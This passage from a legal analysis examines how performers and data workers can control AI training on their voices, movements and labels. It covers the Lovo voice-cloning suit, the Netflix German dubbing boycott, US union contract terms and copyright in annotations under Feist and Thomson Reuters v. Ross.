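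Lovo also claimed fair use, the US exception that allows some unlicensed copying. It argued, among other things, that the training could not have harmed any market for the recordings because the actors themselves said they had made them for Lovo's internal or academic use. This argument relies on the same promise of limited use that Lovo is accused of breaking. The actors answered that the originals and the clones serve the same purpose, commercial voice-over, and that customers now subscribe to Lovo instead of hiring them.

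*New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*, an analysis by Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami from the law firm Skadden, distinguishes voice cloning from cases about text or images in which the developer was not trying to replicate the original. That difference should help the actors. But they lost work to imitations of their voices, which copyright permits, and a court might refuse to count that loss as harm to the recordings.

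Oetken will not rule unless the case restarts. He had scheduled a hearing for June 16, 2026, but Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy on May 27, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). In Chapter 7, a trustee sells a company's assets and pays its creditors. Oetken stayed the case on May 28, because a bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company.

Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that the petition listed $245,224 in assets and $17,788 in liabilities. That liabilities figure is too small to include a serious estimate of what Lovo might owe two actors, let alone the class of voice actors they hoped to represent. The actors can still file a claim in the bankruptcy court or ask it to lift the stay. Even if state law protects their voices, they may recover very little money, and the 2025 opinion remains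 a trial court's preliminary ruling, which other judges may follow or ignore.

### The British list of performances

British law gives performers rights separate from copyright. A performer can generally object if someone records a qualifying performance, or copies the recording, without consent. Under section 180 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the performance must be live and must be a dramatic performance (including dance and mime), a musical performance, a reading or recitation of a literary work, or a variety act or similar presentation. A studio session can count as live. US federal law has a similar right only for live music.

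This definition depends on what kind of act took place, whereas the "objectively identifiable" test in the games contract depends on whether anyone recognizes the performer. Relying on the kind of act can lead to odd results when a company records people to train a model.

| Session | Is it a performance under section 180? | Does US copyright help the performer? | Does New York's publicity law help against a commercial clone? |
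| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An actor reads a script aloud | Yes, if the script is a literary work | Only against copying of the recording, if the actor owns it | Yes, if people recognize the voice |
| Someone chats without a script for a speech dataset | Doubtful | As above, and perhaps for the words | Yes, if people recognize the voice |
| Someone walks in a sensor suit | Doubtful, unless they are acting | Not for an ordinary walk | Unlikely, unless the result is recognizable |

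A script does not have to be well written to count as a literary work. Advertising copy can qualify, and so probably can most of the sentences that companies write for voice training. It would be harder to argue that a list of isolated words or numbers qualifies.

The unscripted speaker isn't reading or reciting anything. An improvised scene could count as drama, but an hour of talk about holidays probably could not. The speaker may have a copyright claim instead, because British law treats spoken words as a literary work once someone has recorded them, and the speaker is normally the author. A script reader therefore has performers' rights in reading somebody else's words, while the unscripted speaker may own the words but have no performers' rights. This distinction is strange if a company wants only the sound of their voices.

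A plain walk for motion capture is neither dance nor mime. If the director asks for the walk of a frightened old man, it becomes something like acting, so protection could depend more on the director's instruction than on the movement. Andi Norris's crawling creatures would have a good claim to be performances. Even data as abstract as the sensor readings behind an animated skeleton could well count as a recording, because the Act defines a film broadly, as a recording from which a moving image can by any means be produced.

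Even work that clearly counts as a performance gets limited protection. British performers' rights cover recordings and copies of them, but not a synthetic voice that imitates a performer without reproducing a recording. This gap is much like the one in section 114(b). The actors' union Equity has campaigned since 2022 for Parliament to close the British gap. English law also has no general right of publicity. A famous person can sue over a false endorsement, but must show that it misled the public.

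### Laws that protect the person

In the United States, state publicity laws go further because they protect a person's identity, whatever the person was doing when recorded. In California's best-known voice case, from 1988, a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue after an advertising agency working for Ford hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. California's statute covered only a person's actual voice, so the court relied on judge-made law. The court limited the right to distinctive, widely known voices that someone deliberately imitates to sell a product.

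Newer statutes no longer require a person to be famous. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers simulations of a person's voice and can also apply to companies that supply tools made mainly for unauthorized imitation. Illinois added digital replicas to its publicity law in 2025. These statutes mostly don't mention movement. Illinois comes closest to covering it, because its law defines identity as any attribute by which an ordinary viewer or listener would identify someone, which might include a famous dancer's way of moving.

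Two pending suits test how much resemblance is enough. David Greene, a former host on the US public radio network NPR, says Google copied his voice for a synthetic podcast host in NotebookLM, a research tool. Coats (2026) reported in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* that a California judge refused to dismiss the case. Google has said the voice came from a professional actor it hired. If that is true, the case involves the kind of new actor Oetken imagined, and a victory for Greene could limit someone else's right to sell a similar voice.

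In the other suit, the songwriter Jason Isbell and several other musicians accuse the AI music company Suno of exploiting their identifying attributes. They rely on the publicity laws of more than a dozen states. Users can type an artist's name and get songs and cover art that evoke the artist, according to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026). The newsletter reported in November that a judge had let the case continue.

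A federal right would spare them that patchwork. The NO FAKES Act, which senators reintroduced in April 2025, would let people control realistic digital replicas of their voice or likeness, and would make some companies liable for tools designed to produce unauthorized ones. The proposal had changed little for performers by 2026, when the musicians still relied on state law.

### The voice as biometric data

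Illinois has a second law that may matter more for training, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires a company to give notice and get a written release before collecting certain identifiers, including a "voiceprint". People can sue without showing that they are famous or have lost work, and damages start at $1,000.

In 2026 a group of Illinois journalists and audiobook narrators sued Google, Meta, Amazon and six other companies under this law. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* reports their claim that the companies built commercial voice systems from voiceprints gathered on the internet and elsewhere, without written consent. The complaints, as quoted by Common Dreams, describe a voiceprint as "a mathematical capture of the acoustic features" of a voice, such as pitch and timbre. Oetken found that copyright does not protect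 these qualities. If the plaintiffs are right, a company may be free under copyright to imitate a voice's timbre but still need written permission to measure it.

The voice actors' suits against Google and Meta face a problem of definition, because a voiceprint is supposed to identify someone, while a speech model may only learn how people in general talk. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that both companies asked judges in the summer to dismiss the cases.

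Judges ruled differently in two other voiceprint cases that ordinary people brought against Meta. A California federal judge let an Illinois woman's case continue because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a form that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*. In the other case, a judge dismissed the claim because the user had agreed to Meta's use of his personal data when he opened a Facebook account, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*. The second ruling could be a problem for a narrator who recorded every audiobook under a careful contract but also has a Facebook account.

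### Using "data" as leverage

Performers in the games strike resented being treated as data, but data protection law covers personal data whether or not it records a performance. In October 2025 Equity threatened to use that law by organizing mass subject access requests. In the UK, people can ask an organization whether it holds their personal data, and can usually get a copy and find out what it is used for and where it came from. The organization normally has a month to reply and cannot charge for an ordinary request.

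A recording of an identifiable person is personal data whether or not section 180 covers it. The chatting speaker and the walker in the sensor suit therefore have much the same right to ask about their recordings as the actor with a script, provided the company can link the files to them. Equity hoped that the burden of answering thousands of requests at once would push technology companies and producers toward a collective agreement.

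However, an access request doesn't produce payment, and a company may reply that it cannot find one speaker among millions of clips or that its finished model contains no personal data. The answers also go privately to the people who ask, so outsiders cannot easily judge what the threat achieved. By December 2025 the union had added a more traditional threat. In an indicative ballot, 99% of the film and television members who voted said they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure protections against AI. Unlike an access request, which can also turn up old recordings, refusal affects only future ones.

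### Would a new right help?

Lehrman and Sage's case is a good argument for a new right. They asked sensible questions and got written answers, but federal law still gave them almost no protection against the clones. They had their strongest claim because they lived in New York, and they met its one-year time limit partly because of how the software works. A national right could make protection depend on neither where people live nor how the software works.

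The free-expression objection is serious because people imitate voices for good reasons, including parody, biography and news. New York's law exempts newsworthy uses and matters of public interest, and the NO FAKES bill has exceptions for similar purposes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has warned that platforms would still remove lawful material to avoid lawsuits. The problem seems manageable when a tool sells a near-perfect clone of a working actor, since people could still joke about the actor if that sale were banned. The problem is much harder to manage when a singer merely sounds like someone else.

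Performers have at least as much reason to worry about signing the right away. Oetken used two cases to show the danger of making identity transferable. The explorer Jacques Cousteau assigned his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society, which later stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her own business. In the other, a court ordered a social media influencer to hand over her accounts to a company that had bought trademark rights in her name, though an appeals court later set aside part of the ruling. A young actor with no bargaining power could sell the lifetime rights to their voice for about the same amount as Sage's $400.

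Under the NO FAKES bill, a living person could license a replica for at most ten years but could not transfer the right itself. That is a sensible minimum, though ten years is a long time in a voice actor's career. A non-transferable right against realistic replicas, with short licenses for specific uses, would have helped Sage and Lehrman. It would do little for someone whose recorded walk improves a motion model but who can't be recognized in the result.

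## Does agreeing to be recorded mean agreeing to AI training?

Even performers with strong rights in their voices usually sign some of them away in the contract for a recording job. A single signature can appear to give permission to record the performer, use the recording in a particular film or audiobook, train an AI system on it, and generate new performances from it.

A dubbing studio needs permission to record an actor and use the recording, but it can dub a film without training an AI model. Training a model on an actor's recordings is also separate from generating speech in the actor's voice. A company might train a noise filter on the recordings and never generate a word in that voice. Or it might copy the voice from a few seconds of audio, using a model trained on other people's speech. A contract can therefore allow one and forbid the other, and many older contracts mention neither.

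### Owning the recording without owning the voice

The Beijing Internet Court ruled on such a gap in April 2024. A voice actor surnamed Yin had made recordings for a media company, which owned the copyright in them. The media company gave them to a software company and let it copy and modify them for its own products. The software company turned one recording into a text-to-speech voice and sold it through a cloud service. Yin found out only when works Yin had never narrated spread through several apps in what sounded like Yin's voice. Yin traced them to a voice-over platform that had bought access to the product.

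The court held that copyright in a recording does not include a right to let others process the speaker's voice with AI. China's civil code protects a person's voice under the same rules as their likeness, and the speaker keeps that protection no matter who owns the recording. It extends to a synthetic voice if the public, or listeners in the relevant field, can connect that voice to the speaker by its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. The court compared the synthetic voice with the speaker's and found them highly consistent.

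The Beijing court ordered the platform and the software company to apologize. It also ordered the media company and the software company to pay Yin 250,000 yuan, about $35,000. The platform owed no damages because the court found that it was not at fault in buying the product. Owning the recordings did not give the actors control of their voices in the Lovo case, or the media company control of Yin's voice in Beijing.

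In a case that the same court publicized in 2025, an online shop had promoted a book with videos that used an education expert's image and an AI imitation of the expert's voice. The court held the shop liable, which extended protection beyond professional voice actors. That case involved no recording contract, however, so Yin's case remains more useful to performers who have signed one. Yin's claim depended on people being able to recognize the voice, and it would have been much weaker if the software company had blended Yin's recording with a thousand others into a voice that nobody could identify.

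German courts also treat the voice as part of the person. In August 2025 a Berlin court ruled against a YouTuber who, without Manfred Lehmann's consent, had advertised with an AI voice very like his. Lehmann is the German voice of Bruce Willis. A few months later, other German dubbing actors received a contract that asked them to consent to AI use of their voices.

### What Netflix asked dubbing actors to sign

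German audiences usually watch foreign films dubbed, and an actor such as Lehmann may voice the same Hollywood star for decades. From January 2026, dubbing actors had to sign new terms to work on Netflix productions. The terms followed an agreement between Netflix and Germany's actors' union, the Bundesverband Schauspiel (BFFS). The text, BFFS's *Netflix-KI-Regelung Synchron-Schauspiel* (2025), treats the four permissions quite differently.

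| Permission | How the actor gives it under the Netflix terms |
| --- | --- |
| To record | By taking the job |
| To use the recording | In the standard contract, for at least 50 years |
| To train Netflix's AI systems | In the standard contract, by one general consent |
| To generate new performances | By separate and express consent |

The general consent covers what Netflix needs to "work with powerful AI systems", optimize them technically, improve their quality and continue using them for its purposes, but it does not use the word "training". The actor gives this consent only "insofar as" the law requires it, so Netflix could argue that some training needs no permission. German copyright law has an exception for text and data mining that a company might rely on.

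The rules on output are stricter. Netflix needs separate consent to use a recognizable copy of the actor's voice for a role outside the job. It also needs separate consent for a "synthetic voice", one that sounds human but belongs to no real person, if the actor's recordings or voice were used to generate it. BFFS therefore won actors a say over output in which nobody can recognize them, which the movement performers in the US games dispute did not get.

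But an actor can't tell by listening that such a voice was made using their recordings, because by definition it sounds like nobody in particular. The agreement also doesn't define what "using" a recording means. Suppose Netflix trains a model on 2,000 dubbing actors and the model then invents a voice for a minor character. On a literal reading, Netflix needs 2,000 separate consents. Netflix could reply that the model made the voice from a written prompt and that the recordings were used only earlier, in training, under the general consent. The agreement expressly provides that the general consent does not override the output rules, which favors the actors, but they would need Netflix's records to prove their case.

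### The boycott

The Verband Deutscher Sprecher:innen (VDS), a professional association of voice actors, supported members who refused to sign. Its chairperson, Anna-Sophia Lumpe, said a large majority of voice actors had refused, though she had no exact figures (Reuters, *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns*, 2026). The association said, "We are creators of art, not sources of data" (Fontana, *Netflix, AI and dubbing artists*, 2026). Performers in the games strike had made nearly the same complaint about the word "data".

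The VDS demanded that consent to AI training "must be voluntary and must not be a prerequisite for employment", according to heise online's *Dispute over AI clause*. It did not ask Netflix to give up AI training, but it also objected that the new terms set no payment for it.

Netflix wrote to the actors that they had misunderstood how it meant to use the recordings. Lumpe said the letter ended by warning that German viewers would get subtitles if the boycott continued. Netflix confirmed sending a letter and told the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk that it did not plan to automate voices without explicit consent. That addresses synthetic voices, but the actors objected to training, which the same contract already permitted. Fontana asked why Netflix wanted a general consent to free training if it had no plan for fully automated dubbing, and found no answer. The reason could be harmless, since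 lip-sync tools, speech recognition and quality checks all improve with clean recordings of speech. But if Netflix wanted the recordings only for such tools, it could have written a narrower clause.

The VDS commissioned a legal opinion from the law firm Spirit Legal, which advised actors not to sign the contract. According to heise online's *Clauses in Netflix's new voice actor contract unlawful*, the firm argued that the training clause doesn't clearly define the type of use, and that a general consent undermines the promise of separate consent for voice clones. It also criticized terms that waive the actors' rights to information and send disputes to confidential arbitration. Those terms may matter most in practice, because an actor who suspects a synthetic voice would have few ways to find out how Netflix made it.

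### A union against a boycott

BFFS attacked the boycott, arguing that insecure actors were giving up fees and follow-up payments on a "dubious basis" and would lose their roles to others. heise online's *Netflix Dubbing* reports that BFFS has over 4,300 members and the VDS fewer than 700, though the VDS admits only professional voice actors. Marcus Off, a German voice of Johnny Depp, defended the agreement, saying that without it there would be no AI rules at Netflix at all. The dubbing directors' association also sided with Netflix.

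BFFS had deliberately left pay for AI uses out of the agreement. It explained that nobody yet had a reference point for a fair rate, and that it didn't want to fix a bad one. That is a reasonable worry in a new market, but members were already handing over what the union had yet to price, which leaves it less to bargain with once a reference point exists.

The union also commissioned a review of Spirit Legal's opinion by an emeritus professor of copyright law in Berlin. Wandtke (2026) concluded in *Gutachterliche Überprüfung des „Rechtsgutachtens Netflix AI Training“ der Kanzlei Spirit Legal* that the opinion rested on wrong legal premises. Neither document is independent, since each side paid for its own, and a BFFS letterhead lists Wandtke on the union's advisory board. His argument still deserves attention because he explains in detail what a signature does under German law.

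A dubbing actor has performers' rights in Germany because dubbing embodies part of a character. Wandtke notes that newsreaders and people who voice advertisements usually don't. So someone who reads advertising copy is probably a performer under UK law but probably not under German law.

If a performer's contract doesn't clearly cover a use, German law presumes that the performer granted only the rights that the purpose of the contract requires. A contract to dub one series would therefore not normally include AI training. But the presumption doesn't override express terms. Germany's highest civil court once refused a request from BFFS's predecessor to strike down dubbing contracts that took more rights than their purpose required. Wandtke concludes that an express training clause is valid even if parts of it need interpretation. On his reading, Netflix's clause still allows the company only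 to develop, optimize and check the AI systems it uses itself.

On copyright, Wandtke seems to have the stronger argument, because a court is unlikely to ignore a purpose that the parties wrote down. Spirit Legal's case is stronger under the rules on unfair standard terms and data protection law, where it matters how the company obtained the signature, though Wandtke disputes those points too. No German court has yet ruled on such a clause in a dubbing contract.

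### Where the dispute stands

By September 2026 the VDS had filed a complaint with Germany's competition authority, asking whether Netflix was abusing its market position toward dubbing actors. Hesse (2026) reported in *Netflix unter Druck* that the association was also supporting several actors' complaint to Berlin's data protection authority.

In November Matti Klemm, the German voice of Jason Momoa, announced that he would sue Netflix. He had asked the company for the data it held on him, and he says the reply shows that it had already trained AI systems on his recordings without his knowledge or consent. medianet's *Deutsche Stimme von Jason Momoa will wegen KI-Training Netflix klagen* (2026) reports that Netflix said its use of AI complies with the law and referred to the BFFS agreement. An agreement from 2025 would not obviously excuse training on recordings made earlier under older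 terms. If Klemm's account is right and those terms did not mention AI, the German presumption against unstated rights would help him much more than it helps someone who signed in 2026. His case also suggests that an access request can reveal AI training if the company answers it.

Later that month Netflix and BFFS agreed on higher follow-up pay from January 2027. The yearly pool rises from 475,000 to 750,000 euros, according to figures from the trade service DWDL cited in Schock (2026), *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt*. The money goes to the 15 most successful series and 15 most successful films. The top series would earn about 71,000 euros for its whole German cast, so a cast of 40 would average under 1,800 euros each. Netflix will also pay employer pension contributions for the dubbing it commissions. The announcement did not cover AI training. Actors who refuse the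 clause get no new Netflix work and therefore no share of the new money, so the raise also increases what they lose by refusing.

The clause is still in force. According to *Netflix schafft sich ab* (Peters, 2026), Netflix has recast German voices in *Lupin* and *The Diplomat* because of the dispute, and several of its own productions have appeared without a German soundtrack. The boycott has therefore hurt Netflix somewhat, but the actors who refused have lost roles that some of them had held for years.

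### What US studios must disclose

In the United States, the writers' and actors' unions negotiated terms on AI training in 2026. Neither union won a right to refuse it. They won a duty on studios to give notice of certain licenses and to discuss them. The writers' clause is in the contract text published by WGA (2026), the Writers Guild of America. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes almost the same duty for actors. It arises only if all of these conditions hold:

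1. The studio grants a license.
2. The licensee is a third party that is not affiliated with the studio.
3. The license provides for compensation to the studio.
4. It covers work made under the union's contract, meaning scripts for the writers and recorded pictures or sound for the actors.
5. The licensee will use that work to train a generative AI system.
6. That system is public-facing and commercially available.

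The writers' text also requires the purpose to be creating new outputs, which is true of nearly every generative system. Most ways of training on a studio's library fail at least one condition.

| What the studio does | Must it notify the union? | Condition that decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trains its own model on its own library | No | No license to anyone |
| Licenses the library to a sister company | No | The licensee is an affiliate |
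| Lets an outside developer use it free | No | No compensation to the studio |
| Sells a license for a tool that only the studio's staff will use | No | The system is not public-facing |
| Sells a license for a public video generator | Yes | All conditions hold |

If a studio licenses its library in exchange for free use of the developer's software, the parties could disagree about whether the license "provides for compensation to be paid". A developer that copies films without asking does not trigger the US duty, because the studio has granted no license. The duty would also not have covered the dispute between Netflix and the German actors, because that dispute is about Netflix's own systems.

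The writers' guild could also ask about in-house training in its meetings with each company. At the guild's request, each company must meet with it at least twice a year to discuss how the company uses and plans to use generative AI in making films, though these meetings are also subject to confidentiality agreements.

A studio must notify the union of a paid license to an outside party, but notice gives the union no right to consent or payment. The writers' clause applies once the studio "grants" a license and sets no earlier deadline, so the guild may hear of a deal after the parties have signed it. The guild can ask for a meeting about the license, "including remuneration, if any", and the words "if any" mean there may be none. WGA's plain-language account for members describes this as remuneration for writers, but the contract does not specify that writers would receive it. The account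 also omits several of the conditions, including the one about affiliates. Individual writers and actors have no right to be told, and a confidentiality agreement could stop the union from telling them.

Notice is still useful because a union that knows what studios charge for training licenses can demand a share in the next round of bargaining, although both contracts run until 2030. The writers also kept their right under federal labor law to request information they need to enforce the contract.

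After the 2023 strike, SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* told members that the union had been unable to win a ban on AI training and that courts were still deciding whether training requires consent. The union reserved its right to argue that it does.

The 2026 actors' terms add one consent requirement that affects dubbing. A US producer could previously use an actor's digital replica to speak the part in another language without asking. For films and series that start shooting in July 2027 or later, the producer needs the actor's consent. A US star could therefore veto a German soundtrack that uses a copy of their voice. The German actor who would lose the dubbing job has no say, unless Netflix used that actor's recordings to generate the soundtrack.

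### California's rule on vague clauses

California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, makes a contract's digital replica clause unenforceable if all three of these conditions hold: the clause allows a replica to do work the person would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights in clear, signed terms nor a union whose contract expressly covers replicas. New York has a similar law.

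Suppose an audiobook narrator without a lawyer or union signs a contract that lets the publisher "simulate the narrator's voice by any technology for any purpose". If the publisher uses a clone to narrate the next book, the narrator can argue that the clause is unenforceable. The rest of the contract still stands, so the publisher keeps the original audiobook. If the clause had named the next two books in the series and described how the clone would be used in them, it would probably have been enforceable, even if the narrator was paid little.

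A producer doesn't have to describe a use in advance if it fits the terms of the job and the basic character of the original recording. Repairing a few words of dialogue, for example, is allowed without a description.

AB 2602 regulates the generation of digital replicas, not AI training. A replica must be readily identifiable as the person, so the law does not cover a model that learns from the narrator's recordings but does not reproduce anyone's identifiable voice. The law also does not stop the publisher from hiring only narrators who accept a clause specifying how their replicas will be used.

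### Can consent be free when refusal costs the job?

Employers can make a decent case for broad clauses. Performers have always had to assign rights as a condition of the job, and no studio could release a film if one supporting actor had kept the right to withdraw their scenes. Ordinary editing software now includes AI, so consent limited to today's tools might be out of date within a year. Removing one person from a system trained on thousands of people is also hard. A performer who dislikes the terms can work elsewhere, and according to Fontana, Netflix was the only major studio insisting on such a clause in February 2026. US actors have no better guarantee. When members asked SAG-AFTRA whether a producer could refuse to hire them for withholding consent to a replica, its answer began, "The short answer is yes." Since 2026 a producer must have a business reason for requesting a scan but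 need not volunteer it.

Performers reply that training differs from the rights studios have always needed. Netflix cannot show a dubbed series without the right to play the recording, but it dubbed series for years without a contractual right to train. Training also continues after the job ends, and may help build a system that competes with the performer. To the argument that performers can work elsewhere, they reply that if only one studio demands the clause, that suggests the business can manage without it, and that an individual actor has little leverage when a studio can recast the part.

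The answer depends on whether the law treats the signature as a contract or as consent to data processing. Under German personality law, Wandtke explains, consent is involuntary if someone obtained it by force, unlawful threat or deception. Losing a role isn't on that list. The European Union's data protection regulation sets a stricter test. Regulators must look closely at any contract that depends on consent to data processing the contract doesn't need, and a dubbing job that requires AI training fits that description. People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. Spirit Legal argues that this right means little once a model has been trained on a voice, because nobody can fully delete the voice from the model.

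Even if the actors won on that point, the training might continue, because data protection law allows companies to use personal data on grounds other than consent. Netflix could claim a legitimate interest in improving its systems. It would then have to weigh that interest against the actors' interests, and they could object. They would be better off than if they had signed away the right to object.

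A studio doesn't have to put AI training into the same signature as the job, though employers are right that it can't renegotiate for every software update. Netflix already asks separately for voice copies. It could do the same for training, state a price, and cast the part before opening the actor's answer. Netflix would lose very little if most actors agreed, while widespread refusal would suggest that the signatures it now collects are weak evidence of consent.

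## Can a label, a ranking or a model answer have an author?

A dubbing actor can refuse to sign an AI clause because the law already gives performers rights that a studio has to obtain from them. People who label images, rank a chatbot's replies or write answers for it to copy have no such rights. If they want to control how developers reuse their work, or to charge for it, they mostly have to rely on copyright. Copyright doesn't protect voices, as Lehrman and Sage found, and it protects only works that have an author.

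### Why hard work earns no copyright

The leading US case is about a phone book. Rural Telephone Service, a small Kansas phone company, published a directory of its customers. Feist Publications, which made directories for larger areas, asked to license the listings. When Rural refused, Feist copied them anyway, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The US Supreme Court ruled against Rural because copyright requires independent creation "plus a modicum of creativity" and nobody is the author of a fact. In *Feist Pubs., Inc. v. Rural Tel. Svc. Co., Inc*, O'Connor (1991) wrote for the court that Rural had put in enough effort to make the directory useful, but "insufficient creativity to make it original".

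The ruling ended a theory called "sweat of the brow", under which some US courts had let publishers claim copyright in a list because compiling it was hard work. So a data worker who spends 300 hours carefully marking tumors on X-rays gets no copyright for that effort alone.

EU law reaches much the same conclusion. A work must be its author's "own intellectual creation", which the EU's Court of Justice takes to mean that the author made free and creative choices and so left a personal mark. In 2011 the court held that a portrait photograph can qualify, because the photographer chooses the pose, the lighting and the framing. In 2012 it held that the labor and skill behind football fixture lists could not make the lists original. If rules determine the result, it is not original, however hard the rules are to apply. Length matters much less, and in 2009 the court accepted that copyright could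 cover even an 11-word extract from a newspaper article.

### The item, the dataset and the investor

Copyright can protect a single item, such as one caption, or the selection and arrangement of a whole collection, even a collection of bare facts. A company that chooses 50,000 street photographs and invents a scheme of categories may well own a copyright in that selection and scheme. The protection is thin, since a rival who takes the labels but selects and sorts them differently may not infringe. It also goes to whoever made those choices, and a worker who labels 900 of the photographs chose neither the pictures nor the categories.

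The EU also grants a right that requires no creativity. Under a 1996 directive, whoever invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can, for 15 years, stop others from extracting a substantial part of those contents. Only makers based in the EU can claim the right, and the United States has no equivalent. The directive's preamble describes the maker as the person who takes the initiative and the risk of investing, and it expressly excludes subcontractors. A freelance labeler is more or less a typical subcontractor, so she cannot hold the right that best fits a labeled dataset.

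The company can't be sure of the EU database right either. In a 2004 case between the British Horseracing Board and the bookmaker William Hill, the Court of Justice held that money spent on finding existing material counts as investment, but money spent on creating the data does not. A company that has paid for a million labels would therefore want to argue that its workers only recorded what was already there, such as the position of a car in a photograph. That argument is weaker for a preference between two answers, which nobody held until the company asked. It also requires the company to describe its workers as recorders of facts, whom copyright does not treat as authors.

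### Counting the room for choice

Dana, the hypothetical freelancer, recorded lines, wrote a model answer and ranked four chatbot outputs in one day. We can roughly measure how much choice each task leaves her by counting its possible results. A choice between two options carries one bit of information, and each further bit doubles the number of options. The table's figures for text use the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate that ordinary English carries about one bit per character.

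| Dana's contribution | Possible results, in bits | Is the single item likely to be original? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A box drawn round a car | About 38 | No |
| A choice between two answers | 1 | No |
| A ranking of four answers | About 4.6 | Very doubtful |
| A two-sentence reason for the choice | About 200 | Perhaps |
| A rubric with 12 criteria | About 1,000 | Probably, in its wording |
| A 500-word demonstration | About 2,750 | Yes |

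No court counts bits, and Dana's box is an example of why doing so would be a mistake. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels allows about 250 billion different boxes, which is where the 38 bits come from. But Dana's instructions tell her to draw the smallest box that contains the whole car, and a careful colleague would draw the same one to within a pixel or two. Almost all of the information in the box is therefore about where the car is. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit took a similar view of part numbers in 2004. It refused copyright for numbers that a fastener maker had assigned by a fixed system, because the system left the maker nothing to choose.

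A choice between two answers has the opposite problem. It may be entirely personal, but it contains no expression beyond "B". If Dana could own that, she would have a claim against everyone else who preferred B. A ranking of four has 24 possible orders, and log₂ 24 is about 4.6. (The six pairwise comparisons inside it would carry six bits if they were independent, but someone who puts A above B and B above C has already settled A against C.)

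The ranking has some chance of protection, because US courts have protected numbers that express a judgment. In the 1990s, two appeals courts found originality in published estimates of used-car values and of wholesale prices for collectible coins, because the editors had used judgment to arrive at each figure. Dana could argue that she does the same when she gives an answer six out of seven. The labelers behind InstructGPT agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so this judgment does vary from person to person. But the editors chose their own figures, while Dana picks from a seven-point scale that somebody else wrote. US courts also apply a rule called merger, under which anyone may use an expression if its idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

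Ranking more answers doesn't strengthen Dana's copyright claim either. If she ranks 600 sets of four answers, her rankings together carry about as much information as her 500-word demonstration, but she would still have a solid claim to the demonstration and almost none to the rankings.

Dana has a stronger claim to authorship if she explains her choice in writing. She might type that B takes the user's panic seriously and proposes one manageable step, while A sounds impatient. In principle, that is long enough to satisfy the European court's 11-word example. But the US Copyright Office refuses to register short phrases, and a US court might say that there are only so many ways to make the point. A full paragraph of reasons would be much safer, though less so if a form makes every worker begin "Response B is better because it is more..."

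US copyright can protect a rubric's wording but not the standards it sets. Dana's rubric might award three points if the reply acknowledges the user's stress before giving advice, and deduct two if it tells the user to stop worrying. Her wording can be original, and perhaps so can her selection of 12 criteria from the hundred she might have used. But copyright excludes systems and methods, so another company can adopt the same standards in its own words, for example by having a language model paraphrase the rubric.

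The demonstration easily meets the originality requirement. House rules on tone and format limit the choices but don't determine the words. Tasks with essentially one right answer, such as putting a list in alphabetical order, are exceptions. US copyright also requires a human author, so if Dana starts from a machine's draft, she can claim copyright only in her own changes.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

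Courts have hardly dealt with the authorship of training labels, but one US case comes close because it concerned short professional summaries that a rival used to train an AI system. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write "headnotes" that summarize the points of law in each court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built a non-generative AI search engine that answered legal questions with passages from those opinions. Ross asked for a license to Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

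Ross then bought training data from LegalEase. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions. The drafters were doing skilled annotation and had to label at least one passage as great, one as good, one as topical and one as irrelevant. A memo with four passages could be labeled in 24 ways, the same as the number of ways to rank four chatbot answers. The drafters relied on thousands of headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had already linked to the headnote.

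Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence in 2020. Judge Stephanos Bibas at first left most of the case to a jury, because he thought a headnote's originality depended on how much it overlapped with the judicial opinion, which nobody owns. He had changed his mind by February 2025, when Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, compared the editor to a sculptor, who makes a work by choosing what to cut from a block of marble. On this view, even a headnote that quotes the opinion word for word can be original, because the editor decided which words mattered. He also found Westlaw's index of legal topics original, even if a computer program did most of the sorting and any first-year law student would recognize the headings.

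This set the threshold for authorship very low, but Bibas was stricter about copying. He reasoned that the less original expression a work contains, the closer the copy must be to infringe. He compared 2,830 headnotes one by one with the memo questions and the opinions, and ruled for Thomson Reuters on the 2,243 where the question closely tracked the headnote but not the opinion. A question that matched both might have come from the opinion, which anyone may copy. Thomson Reuters had accused Ross of copying 21,787 headnotes, so the ruling settled about a tenth of them.

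Ross relied on the merger doctrine, arguing that a good headnote has to follow the court's language, so a better headnote contains less of the editor's own expression. Some of Thomson Reuters' other rivals supported Ross in *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025). Bibas answered in one sentence that there are many ways to express a point of law. The argument deserved a fuller answer, though it applies mostly to headnotes that stay close to the opinion, which Bibas had excluded from his ruling.

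Ross also argued fair use, for which courts weigh four factors. According to Sookman (2025), in *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross*, Ross won on two of them, the nature of the work and the amount used. Bibas gave more weight to the purpose of the copying, which was to build a competing product, and the most to its effect on the market. He included markets that Thomson Reuters might develop later, such as one for headnotes as AI training data.

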